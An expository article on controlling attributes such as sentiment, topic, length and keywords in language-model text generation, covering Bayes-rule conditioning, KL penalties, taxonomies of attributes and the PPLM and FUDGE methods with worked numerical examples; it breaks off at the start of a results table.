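# Attribute control in text generation: semantic, structural and lexical properties

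## Text generation and what it means to control an attribute

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a property, called an attribute, that a user picks in advance, such as a positive tone, a given topic, a fixed number of words or the presence of a keyword. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) sorts attributes into semantic, structural and lexical ones, and adds that the text should still be fluent, sensible and readable. An ordinary language model learns from a large body of text how likely any given piece of writing is, but it has no setting for tone or length. A control method has to provide one, and much of the difficulty is in doing so without making the writing worse.

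### From a prefix to a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its input at each step is a prefix, the user's prompt plus whatever the model has produced so far. For that prefix, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

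In a simplified example, only the tokens "great", "awful" and "served" can follow the prefix "The food was", and their logits are 1.00, 1.41 and 1.92. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The program draws one token at random in those proportions, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rules for drawing a token. Greedy search always takes the most likely token (here "served"), so it can miss a more likely text that begins with a less likely word. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and a temperature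 of 0.5 raises the probability of "served" from 0.5 to about 0.66. These settings change how varied the text is without targeting any attribute, so a low temperature can make a likely complaint more likely as well as a likely compliment.

Token probabilities multiply into the probability of a text. If "served" has probability 0.5 and "cold" has probability 0.1 after it, the continuation "served cold" has probability 0.05. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

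p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". So although the model only ever outputs probabilities for the next token, it implicitly assigns a probability to every possible text.

### Control as conditioning

Write a for the attribute. The base model, meaning the language model before any control, supplies p(x). What the user wants is a sample from p(x|a), the distribution of texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

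p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the chance that the base model produces a text with the attribute. It is the same for every x, so it only rescales the result, and the rule simplifies to p(x|a) ∝ p(x)p(a|x), where ∝ means "proportional to". The new factor p(a|x) is the score of an attribute model, a classifier or word list that rates how strongly a text shows the attribute. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on this formula. The formula is useful because the base model already provides p(x), which takes a lot of computation to learn, while the attribute model can be small and need little computation.

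The same rule works one token at a time. Suppose the attribute is positivity, and the attribute model gives a score of 0.9 if the next token is "great", 0.05 if it is "awful" and 0.5 if it is "served", which could lead to positive or negative text. Multiplying each base probability by its score, then dividing by the sum of the products, 0.445, gives new probabilities that add up to 1.

| Next token | Base model | Positivity score | Product | Controlled | Controlled, score cubed |
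|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| awful | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| served | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The probability of "awful" drops nearly to zero, and that of "great" doubles. "Served" remains the most likely word because the base model assigns it a high probability and the text can still turn out positive after it. In practice, programs do this calculation in logarithms, adding the log of each word's attribute score to its logit.

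The total of 0.445 is the probability that the base model, without control, continues "The food was" into a positive text, so it is the attribute score of the prefix itself. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, state that, in general, the ideal score of a prefix is the average of the ideal scores of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Each controlled step therefore multiplies a base probability by the score after the token and divides by the score before it. Over a whole text the intermediate scores cancel, leaving p(x)p(a|x)/p(a), so token-by-token control with exact scores samples exactly from the target distribution.

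The last column of the table shows control strength, which sets how far the attribute can move the output away from the base model. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) raises the attribute score to a power ω greater than 1 before multiplying it by the base model's probability. With ω = 3, "great" rises to 0.70 and "served" falls to 0.30. With ω = 0, every score becomes 1, so the base model's probabilities stay unchanged.

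Any ω other than 1 departs from Bayes' rule, which is why Yang and Klein (2021) chose not to adjust the strength of their method in *FUDGE*. A large ω also penalises openings merely for leaving the attribute undecided, which pushes the text to show the attribute early. Suppose half the finished texts beginning "The food was served" are plainly positive (score 1) and half plainly negative (score 0). Cubing the scores of the finished texts leaves their average at 0.5, but cubing the score of the unfinished prefix lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125.

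### Why the exact calculation is hard

The score of 0.5 for "served" depends on how the text might continue, because positivity is a property of the finished text and the food might be served cold or with a smile. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) explain in *TRACE Back from the Future* that computing the score exactly requires rating the finished text for every possible continuation, weighting each rating by the continuation's probability, and adding the results. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and twenty tokens left to write, there are about 10⁸⁶ continuations.

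Rejection sampling avoids the sum by generating whole texts and discarding those that lack the attribute. This works well when p(a) is 0.445 but is impractical for rare attributes. When Yang and Klein used GPT-2 to complete 154 Shakespearean couplets from their opening lines, the unmodified model's success rate at producing rhyming couplets in iambic pentameter was zero.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact conditioning is NP-hard, so no fast way to do the sum is known in general. The difficulty depends on the attribute, though. A requirement that concerns only the first few tokens, such as opening with "Dear Madam", is trivial to meet, because the program can start from those tokens and continue. An exact syllable count is hard because it depends on everything up to the last word. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*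 (2026) describes an example from Wu in which the desired text is a random number followed by its prime factors. A program that can work in any order can pick the primes first and multiply them, but one that must commit to the number first, and keeps no notes beyond the text itself, then has to factor it.

So practical methods approximate the score. Yang and Klein train a classifier on unfinished texts, which they make by cutting each finished example at every token and giving each fragment the label of the whole. The classifier learns to predict from a fragment whether the finished text will have the attribute. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, and after seven syllables the system produced "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear". Other methods sample a few continuations and average their ratings, which is slow and, for rare attributes,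 noisy.

Weng and colleagues instead replace the base model, for this sum only, with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model for which the sum over all futures can be computed exactly and efficiently. This adds about 10% to generation time, but the scores are exact only for the simple model's futures, which can differ from the base model's. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) narrows that gap by using the base model's representation of the prefix to inform the simple model, which adds 14% to generation time.

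### Staying near the base model

The standard measure of how far control has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a controlled distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

with the sum running over all texts x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the worked example, counting only the next token and using natural logarithms, ordinary control gives a divergence of 0.28 and the cubed version 0.72. For whole texts nobody can compute it exactly, since the sum has infinitely many terms. Researchers sample texts from q and average the log ratio, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is noisy enough to come out negative at times, which the true value never is.

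*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the divergence between two models over whole texts equals the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences. A method that diverges from the base model by 0.28 at each of fifty tokens therefore diverges by 14 in total. Exact conditioning diverges far less. Its total never exceeds log(1/p(a)), which is 0.81 in the restaurant example however long the text is, because once the text is almost certain to be positive, the scores stop changing and tokens follow the base model's probabilities. The same bound shows why rare attributes require more divergence. For a strict yes-or-no attribute, the total is exactly log(1/p(a)), or about 6.9 if one text in a thousand has the attribute.

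Distance matters mostly because of fluency, the quality of being grammatical, coherent and easy to follow. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for gardening advice that yields "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which is on topic but ungrammatical. The base model is the only part of the formula that carries information about good prose. A positivity classifier may well give "great great great great" its top score, and a method that optimized for that score alone would end up producing similar text.

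Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this argument precise for training. Let r(x) be a reward for showing the attribute. If training maximises the average reward and nothing else, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie). This happens even when the reward is perfect, and in practice it appears as repetition and lost fluency. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty, so that training maximises

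average reward − β · KL(q‖p)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best solution is then proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a short proof: rearranged, the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between q and that solution, so it peaks when the two coincide. Now let the reward be the logarithm of the attribute score. The solution becomes p(x) · p(a|x) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1 this is Bayes' rule again, and β = 1/3 cubes the score of each finished text. Control strength and the penalty for leaving the base model are the same dial, read from opposite ends.

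How much a given push towards an attribute reduces fluency varies a good deal. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations. In its simplified model, most tokens that express the wanted concept become more likely as the push gets stronger, reach a peak and then decline, while probability concentrates on a few tokens. The usable range of strengths lies between no effect and collapse, and it shifts with the prompt.

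Measurements differ on how much steering reduces text quality. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a mean coherence score of 49.3 for steered text against about 88 for prompted text. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), fluency fell only from 4.16 to 3.98 on a five-point scale. The two experiments steered towards different things and scored quality differently, so their results can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that steering doesn't reduce quality by a fixed amount.

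### Where control can enter

There are four places to intervene between a user's wish and the finished text.

- Training changes the model's weights, using examples of the attribute or a reward for it, and typically has to be repeated for each new attribute.
- The prompt states the request in the prefix and leaves the model alone, which is cheap but sensitive to small changes of wording.
- Internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from prefix to logits, can be shifted during generation, for instance with a steering vector.
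- The choice of the next token can be changed after the model has produced its logits, as in the restaurant example.

These categories overlap slightly. Dathathri and colleagues' method uses a classifier to adjust activations, yet Liang and colleagues classify it under decoding, the stage where tokens are chosen. Korbak and colleagues argue that training and decoding can target the same distribution, training by fitting new weights to it and decoding by drawing samples from it. A disappointing result can therefore have two causes, which need different fixes. Either the attribute model rewards the wrong thing, or it rewards the right thing but the method ends up too far from the target distribution.

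## Semantic, structural and lexical attributes

The attribute determines whether an attribute model has to be a trained classifier or can be a few lines of code. Zhang and colleagues divide attributes into semantic, structural and lexical categories, which concern roughly what a text conveys, how it is organised and which words it contains. Other surveys use different categories, and some common attributes change category from one survey to the next.

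### Analysis in reverse

Zhang and colleagues define each category by the familiar language analysis task that it reverses. Semantic attributes reverse classification. For example, sentiment control starts with the label "positive" and generates a review that a sentiment classifier would give that label.

Controlling structural attributes is the reverse of parsing or information extraction. A parser takes a sentence and returns a tree that shows its grammar, while an extraction program might take an article about a footballer and return a table with a name, club and date of birth. The generation task is to write a sentence that has a given tree, or a paragraph that reports a given table. Controlling lexical attributes is the reverse of a much simpler task, checking whether certain words occur in a text.

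Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Unified Controllable Text Generation via Regular Expression Instruction*, count topic, sentiment, format and toxicity as semantic attributes. They count data tables, syntax trees and parts of speech as structural, and keywords, their position and the length of the text as lexical. Their method makes it understandable to group length with keywords, even though a limit of ten words doesn't favour any particular word. They write each request as a regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against a text. One pattern can require "stood", then any text, then "field", and a word count sets the length.

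Zhang and colleagues evaluate semantic attributes with classifiers, and structural and lexical attributes with rules. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also handles structural and lexical requirements together, using the same code-based reward for both, while semantic requirements need a written rubric and a judge. Its extraction procedure collected 8,887 requirements that code could check from about 5,000 prompts. About 31% of them required a word or phrase, 22% set the number of paragraphs and 18% fixed how the text should begin.

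### Rival schemes

Liang and colleagues divide control into content control and attribute control. Content control covers structure (formats such as poems and recipes, headings and paragraphs, and length) and vocabulary (required and prohibited words). Attribute control covers safety, sentiment, style and topic. This use of "attribute" is narrower than the usual one, which also includes properties such as word count.

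*Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) divides constraints into five categories: lexical, format, semantic, syntactic and utility. Utility covers overall qualities such as readability, style and faithfulness to a source. The categories still overlap, since the paper discusses politeness under both semantic and utility constraints. It puts length under format, while *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether a text follows instructions, puts length in a separate "numeric" type. The four schemes each classify length differently.

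The schemes disagree more substantially about topic. Lorandi and Belz (2023), in *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation*, sort the attributes in 19 papers into polarity, content and syntactic control. Polarity covers sentiment and toxicity, which they see as different attitudes towards otherwise similar content. Content covers topic and required sets of words, such as "burger", "good" and "fries". Zhang and colleagues instead group topic with sentiment, separately from keywords. Both groupings have some merit. A classifier can recognise both topic and sentiment, but choosing a topic, like choosing keywords, determines what the text is about, while choosing a sentiment does not.

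Some surveys sort methods instead. In *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov (2020) classify methods by the part of the generation process they change: the starting state, the input at each step, the computations inside the network, the output or the training objective. The 2023 survey by Lorandi and Belz has a second scheme, which separates methods that train a new model, fine-tune an existing one, extract a separate representation of the attribute, or change token probabilities. Six of the 19 papers combine two or more of these and fall into a "hybrid" group, so sorting by method also produces borderline cases.

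A classification of methods helps people build systems, but attributes need their own classification because the choice of method depends partly on the attribute. Prabhumoye and colleagues discuss methods that begin generation from a latent variable, a compact numerical code learned from data. These methods suit style and topic but work poorly when the text has to include specific facts, keywords or names.

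### What "hard" and "soft" mean

Liang and colleagues also call content control "hard" and attribute control "soft". The most useful definition of a hard constraint is a requirement that a text either meets or fails and that a program can check with fixed rules, such as a limit of 100 words. A text can meet a soft constraint, such as a cheerful tone, to varying degrees, and a classifier or a reader has to judge how well it does so.

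Researchers use "hard" and "soft" in several other ways. For Gârbacea and Mei, they are two ways of enforcing the same request. A method that treats a keyword as hard rejects every sentence without that word, while one that treats it as soft only requires a sentence related in meaning. Given the keyword "umbrella", a sentence about walking home in the rain that never uses the word fails the hard test but does quite well on the soft one.

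*SEIF* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions, includes word counts and JSON (a standard data format) among its 25 types of soft constraint, though a program can check both. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) treats structure, style and method as soft constraints on the grounds that rules can't handle them. Liang and colleagues classify structure as a hard constraint. The two papers may well mean different things by "structure", since a program can count headings more easily than it can recognise a well-organised argument.

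*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) calls a constraint "symbolic" if a Python function can test the answer and "neural" if a language model has to judge it. The judge model must answer yes or no even when the property is vague, so a pass-or-fail verdict isn't enough to make something a hard constraint. Even cheerfulness can get such a verdict from a judge model or a threshold on a classifier's score.

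### Borderline cases

Topic control can work through words alone. Dathathri and colleagues, for instance, steer text towards a topic with a list of associated words. Topic is a semantic attribute, but the list is a lexical test, so a text's matches with the list may not reflect its topic. An account of a naval blockade might use none of the words on a military list, while a report of a tennis match might use "attack" and "defence" freely.

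Liang and colleagues place the prohibition of harmful terms under vocabulary and detoxification under safety, which seems right because these are different requests. Their example of a harmful remark, "His child is really stupid", contains no swear word, so it would pass a filter that looked only for swearing. The filter would also reject a text that quotes an insult to condemn it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of whether models keep to constraints over several turns, notes that the presence of a forbidden term doesn't show whether the text uses it, repeats the instruction or denies it. For example, a research plan that states "we will not use animal testing" contains the forbidden phrase but obeys the ban.

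Formality usually counts as a semantic attribute, but it can change while the meaning stays nearly the same. "Can't make it, sorry" and "I regret that I am unable to attend" both mean that the writer can't come. They differ in vocabulary and grammar, though no single English word determines how formal a sentence is. Formality is easier to detect in French in one respect, because a writer addressing one person must choose between "tu" and "vous", and a program can look for those pronouns. Prabhumoye and colleagues call formality stylistic (along with sentiment), which is a better description than "semantic".

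Output language has no obvious place in the three-way scheme. Zheng and colleagues describe translation as a requirement to use the target language's vocabulary, which would make output language a lexical attribute, while Gârbacea and Mei list target language under utility. Single words don't determine the language, since "pain" is both an English word and the French word for bread. Programs that identify languages are usually statistical classifiers, like those that recognise sentiment, but people would rarely dispute their results on a full page of French. Whether a check uses rules or a classifier is therefore only a rough guide to how far one can trust it.

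Rhyme and metre are properties of sound. Gârbacea and Mei put them under format, and Liang and colleagues' structural category includes poetry. A program with a pronouncing dictionary can check most cases, but some spellings have two pronunciations. "Wind" rhymes with "pinned" when it means moving air and with "find" when it means to turn or coil, so the program occasionally has to use the meaning of the line to choose the right pronunciation.

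Reading level is easy to calculate and hard to capture. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, a common readability score, estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "The dog sat by the door and waited for us" has ten words and eleven syllables, which gives a readability grade of about 1.3. The same words in reverse order, "Us for waited and door the by sat dog the", get the same grade. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses code to accept or reject texts by difficulty and length, and warns that optimising the readability score alone rewards deleting content. The score is a hard constraint because code can check it, but a teacher's requirement that a seven-year-old understand the text remains a soft constraint.

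Persona, the character a system adopts, is better understood as a set of attributes. A chatbot playing a retired nurse needs a consistent life story, some medical vocabulary and perhaps a brisk manner. Prabhumoye and colleagues list the supposed writer's age and gender as demographic attributes, while Gârbacea and Mei classify personality traits as utility. Each attribute may need a different check, and checking that the life story stays consistent requires comparing several replies.

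Generating text from a table is the most doubtful example of control in Zhang and colleagues' scheme. Liang and colleagues object that including it may blur the line between ordinary language modelling and control. Gârbacea and Mei distinguish more cleanly between a condition, a testable statement about the input, and a constraint, a testable statement about the output. By their definitions a table is a condition, and they leave data-to-text generation out of their survey. They still count agreement with the source as a constraint, which they call faithfulness, but it depends on the table as well as the text. "She was born in 1962" could be faithful to one table but not another. Writing from a table also has little in common with writing in the form of a table, though both can be called "structural".

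### Three questions that the categories combine

Much of the confusion clears up if one asks separately whether a program can check the property, how much of the text the property depends on, and whether it applies to each text or to a collection of texts.

A program may check only part of a request. Zheng and colleagues tested models on filling the gap between two given sentences. In one example, Stephen is at a party, and after the gap he finds that an object is completely broken. The regular expression for the gap is ".*", which any text matches. They don't report a success rate for this task because it is always 100%. The expression doesn't test whether the new sentence explains the breakage, so they compare the output with reference answers, which measures this only indirectly.

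How much text a constraint depends on affects when a method can enforce it. A banned word violates the constraint as soon as it appears, so a program can block it whenever it comes up. A required word can appear at any point, so an unfinished text without it hasn't failed yet. Both constraints are lexical, but the second needs some planning. JSON lies in between, because whether a closing bracket is allowed depends on which brackets were opened earlier. Constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to tokens that would break a rule, has to keep track of those brackets.

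Yidou-Weng and colleagues track required keywords with a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the text token by token and records which keywords have appeared. This lets a program both track progress towards the requirement and check whether it has been met. Methods of this kind satisfied the requirement in 100% of cases, compared with 47.0–98.8% for earlier methods. The guarantee relies on an exact rule for success. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use a different method for toxicity, because no automaton can track an insult that depends on tone and context.

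Some requests apply to a collection of outputs. If a user wants half of all biographies to be about women, no single biography can meet or break the requirement. Zhang and colleagues discuss such distributional constraints alongside pointwise ones, which every output must meet. The term "semantic" describes only the subject of each biography, not the target proportion.

The table applies the three questions to the main examples. "Rules" means fixed code, and "judgement" means a classifier or a reader.

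| Attribute | Usual category | What can check it? | What does it depend on? | Each text or a collection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Semantic | Judgement | Whole text | Each text |
| Topic, defined by a word list | Semantic | Rules, for the list only | Individual words | Each text |
| No toxicity | Semantic | Judgement | Whole text and its context | Each text |
| No swear words from a list | Lexical | Rules | Any one word | Each text |
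| A required keyword | Lexical | Rules | One word, anywhere | Each text |
| Exactly 100 words | Structural or lexical | Rules | Whole text | Each text |
| Valid JSON | Structural | Rules | Whole text, tracked token by token | Each text |
| Rhyming couplets | Structural | Mostly rules | Pairs of line endings | Each text |
| Reading level | Disputed | Rules for the score, judgement for understanding | Whole text | Each text |
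| Formality | Semantic | Mostly judgement | Many small choices | Each text |
| Faithfulness to a table | Structural or utility | Rules for some figures, judgement for the rest | Whole text and the table | Each text |
| Half of biographies about women | Semantic | A count, once each biography has a label | All the biographies | Collection |

*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tags each of its 642 constraints along eight axes, with separate labels for subject matter and method of checking. Another axis records whether an instruction agrees with the model's default behaviour or goes against it, which the semantic, structural and lexical categories don't capture.

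### Where the categories help and where they mislead

Zhang and colleagues' three-way division covers the most common research problems well. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, found that sentiment, topic and included keywords were the most frequent attributes in 110 papers that proposed a control method. All three are easy to classify under the scheme. Researchers can also use it to predict roughly what sort of attribute model they will need, which is probably enough for these familiar cases.

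The labels "semantic", "structural" and "lexical" are less reliable as a guide to choosing a method for a new request. A request that looks semantic may not need a classifier if the user really wants a particular list of words. The label "lexical" can also mislead, because a program can check a text against a list of swear words but can't settle whether the text is offensive, which is what the list is meant to prevent. It is safer to write down the exact test that a finished text must pass, and then ask whether passing it would satisfy the user.

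The categories also don't indicate how difficult a request is. A ban on the word "zebra" and a ban on every word containing the letter "e" are both lexical, and a program can check either instantly. If 999 in 1,000 of the base model's texts already avoid "zebra", exact control needs a KL divergence of only about 0.001. If one text in a billion avoids the letter "e", exact control needs about 20.7, and every sentence has to be worded to avoid the letter.

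## Sentiment and topic: steering with a classifier

Researchers usually build the attribute model for sentiment from labelled reviews. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, annotators graded passages from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and a classifier trained on those grades can estimate how likely a new text is to fall into each grade. For topic, researchers usually use news categories and word lists. AG News provides 120,000 training examples in four classes, including sport, business, and science and technology. A word list needs no training, because a text that mentions orbits and comets is probably about space.

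Sentiment labels from film reviews record opinions, so they fit other kinds of negative text poorly. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards negative sentiment from the opening "The chicken", it wrote about a chickenpox epidemic and a severe flu season, which is bad news rather than a negative opinion. Steering "The pizza" towards the topic of space with a word list produced a passage about a restaurant's seating space. The lists, which came from a teaching website, also contain some odd entries, such as "organ" and "Pacific" under religion and "leave" and "major" under military.

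Classifiers differ in how well they recognise their own labels. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, trained simple ones that scored 90.7 out of 100 on unseen news items and only 47.0 on the five grades of sentiment, where the best system of the time reached 55.5. (The measure is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.)

These definitions are still in use. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) judges topic with classifiers trained on AG News. This could favour a generator trained on the same articles, but a second evaluation with a general language model as judge showed the same overall trends. *ILRR* (2026) uses Dathathri and colleagues' twenty topic prompts and has GPT-4o-mini rate relevance from 1 to 5, because open-ended topics have no ready-made classifier.

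### How PPLM changes a model's activations

Dathathri and colleagues introduced their method, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), in 2019. They tested it on a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which continues a text but was not trained to follow instructions.

GPT-2 is a transformer. Each of its layers stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token in the prefix. To produce the next token, each layer compares the current position with all the stored keys and blends the values according to how well their keys match. Earlier text affects later tokens only through these stored numbers, written H. PPLM changes H but not the model's weights.

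At each token, the program computes the attribute score log p(a|x) and then its gradient g, the direction of change in H that would raise the score fastest. It keeps a running change ΔH, which starts at zero, and updates it by

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient and α is the step size, the main setting for control strength. With γ = 1, as in the sentiment experiments, the division fixes the length of each step at α, however steep the gradient. The program applies the update three times per token for topics and ten times for sentiment, and each update requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

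On its own, this procedure would soon drive the text into nonsense that happens to score well, so PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered next-token distributions, with a weight of 0.01, which the program includes before it takes the gradient. The second comes after the updates. The program runs the model with H + ΔH to get altered probabilities p̃, then mixes them with the base model's probabilities p in a weighted geometric mean:

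new probability ∝ p̃^w · p^(1−w)

with w between 0.8 and 0.95. Because the two factors multiply, a word that the base model considers very unlikely loses ground even when w is close to 1. Suppose the altered model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, while the base model gave the first 0.5 and the second one in a million. With w = 0.9, the mixture gives them 0.79 and 0.21.

The last stage is reranking. The program generates ten texts, discards the most repetitive and keeps those with the highest attribute scores.

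Dathathri and colleagues used two kinds of attribute model. For a topic, the score is the log of the total probability that the model gives to all the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log (p[w₁] + p[w₂] + … + p[wₖ])

Raising this total through the activations also makes related words more likely. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. Listed words should appear occasionally rather than at every step, so for word lists the program scales the gradient to make smaller changes where a listed word is unlikely.

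For sentiment, the attribute model is a classifier with a single layer and roughly a thousand weights per label. It takes the average of GPT-2's internal representations of the text so far, including the token that is about to come. Drawing that token at random would block the gradient, because a choice between separate words has no slope. The program instead feeds in a blend of all the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities. It looks only one token ahead. (With a toxicity classifier and the gradient reversed, the same machinery can suppress toxic text.)

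Dathathri and colleagues show the effect of step size with the opening "The potato" and the science list. At α = 0.01, GPT-2 generated text about researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, it repeated the word "experiment" until the text ended. Stopping the updates after the first twenty tokens prevented much of this repetition.

### What readers made of the output

To test the method, Dathathri and colleagues generated 420 texts per variant for seven topics and 90 per variant for two sentiments. Three annotators compared each pair of texts without knowing their source and marked whether one, both or neither showed the attribute. The majority vote decided the label. The annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

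| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with reranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Altered activations | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Altered activations with reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 3.63 | 76.7% | 3.54 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 | 18.9% | 3.67 |

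CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from the start with codes for topics and styles. Weighted decoding changes only the next-token probabilities, not the activations. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues' version multiplies the probability of every listed word by eleven and divides the remaining probability among all other words.

The last two rows come from separate comparisons, in which full PPLM got somewhat different scores. It scored 56.0% on topic and 70.0% on sentiment against CTRL, and 47.8% and 61.1% against weighted decoding. So PPLM was roughly level with CTRL, a model nearly five times the size of GPT-2, and clearly ahead of weighted decoding.

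The results varied widely by topic. Full PPLM was on topic in 69.4% of politics texts but 27.2% of military ones. CTRL had codes for only five of the seven topics, and its 50.0% average includes 100% for religion and 25% for law. Weighted decoding reached 63.3% on law, well above its overall rate, perhaps because legal vocabulary is so distinctive that repeating it makes a text seem on topic.

Altering the activations lowered fluency by 0.21 points for topic control and by 0.75 for sentiment control, which used more and larger updates. Reranking recovered part of the loss in both cases.

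Human readers also disagreed sharply with a sentiment classifier. Dathathri and colleagues included in their evaluation a GPT-2 model that another team had fine-tuned to write positive text. The classifier labelled 77.8% of its output positive, but the readers judged only 13.3% positive according to the main results table, or 26.7% according to the appendix.

### Why reranking helped sentiment more than topic

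Reranking alone added 22.2 percentage points for sentiment and 4.7 for topic. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to base rates: GPT-2 often writes negative text unprompted, so a batch of ten usually contains some. That is true of negative sentiment, which appeared in 34.8% of uncontrolled texts and 54.8% after reranking. But only 3.7% of uncontrolled texts were positive, a lower rate than for topics, and reranking still raised that to 28.1%. At a 3.7% chance per text, about 31% of batches of ten would contain at least one positive text. Reranking therefore seems to have picked a positive text from nearly every batch that had one, though the figures are rough with only 45 texts per sentiment.

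With altered activations, about half of the topic texts were already on topic, so most batches would have contained several good candidates. A shortage of good candidates therefore can't explain why reranking added under five points for topic, compared with 34 for sentiment.

The topic score is the more likely cause. The sentiment classifier scores the whole passage, while the topic score only adds up the probabilities of listed words, so a text can rank highly because the model repeatedly gives "order" or "state" a high probability. Selection was also stricter for sentiment, where the program kept one text in ten instead of three. Reranking works when the attribute model can tell good texts from bad ones and the base model produces at least a few good ones. The word lists probably didn't meet the first condition.

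### FUDGE and the unfinished sentence

Weighted decoding did not improve sentiment control, scoring 18.9% against 19.3% for GPT-2 alone, even though it applied Bayes' rule at each token, which is correct if the classifier's scores are right. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing activations works better than reweighting the output.

Yang and Klein kept the reweighting and replaced the classifier. Their formula in *FUDGE* is

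p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(a | x₁…xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Here a refers to the finished text, so the classifier trains on fragments labelled with the attribute of the full text. A classifier trained on complete reviews would have little basis for predicting sentiment from a fragment like "The food was".

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) applies this training to real Reuters headlines, each paired with a clickbait version written by a language model. In one pair, both headlines begin "The White House budget chief", then the original continues with "expects delay" and the clickbait version with "reveals shocking delay". The five shared words appear in training once with each label, so from this pair alone, the best score a classifier can give them is 0.5. The score should change only at the sixth word, where the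 generator needs guidance.

The classifier can therefore reward a token for making a listed word more likely later in the text. In a FUDGE sample on the topic of space, GPT-2 wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" wasn't on the word list, but it helped set up "Earth", which was. PPLM's word-list score, by contrast, measures only the chance that the next word is on the list.

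For topics, Yang and Klein trained a small network to predict whether a given word will appear later in the text. With N words on the list, they add

(λ/N) · [log p(w₁ appears later) + … + log p(w_N appears later)]

to each candidate token's logit. This corresponds on average to picking λ words from the list at random and requiring all of them, and λ = 4 in the main tests. The training texts were ten million passages from GPT-2 itself, so the classifier learned how the base model, rather than a human writer, tends to continue a prefix.

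Counting listed words would have been a poor test of success. When Yang and Klein raised the strength of a simple weighted decoder from 4 to 8 in a trial with a fantasy list, the number of listed words per text rose from 0.57 to 1.90, but the share of distinct words in the output fell from 0.33 to 0.04 because the decoder was repeating the list. Perplexity, which measures how surprising another language model finds the text (lower is better), fell from 34.7 to 14.5, so by that measure the writing had improved. They therefore counted how many different words appeared from a second list of related words, which was not given to any method.

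| Method | Unseen topic words per text | Perplexity |
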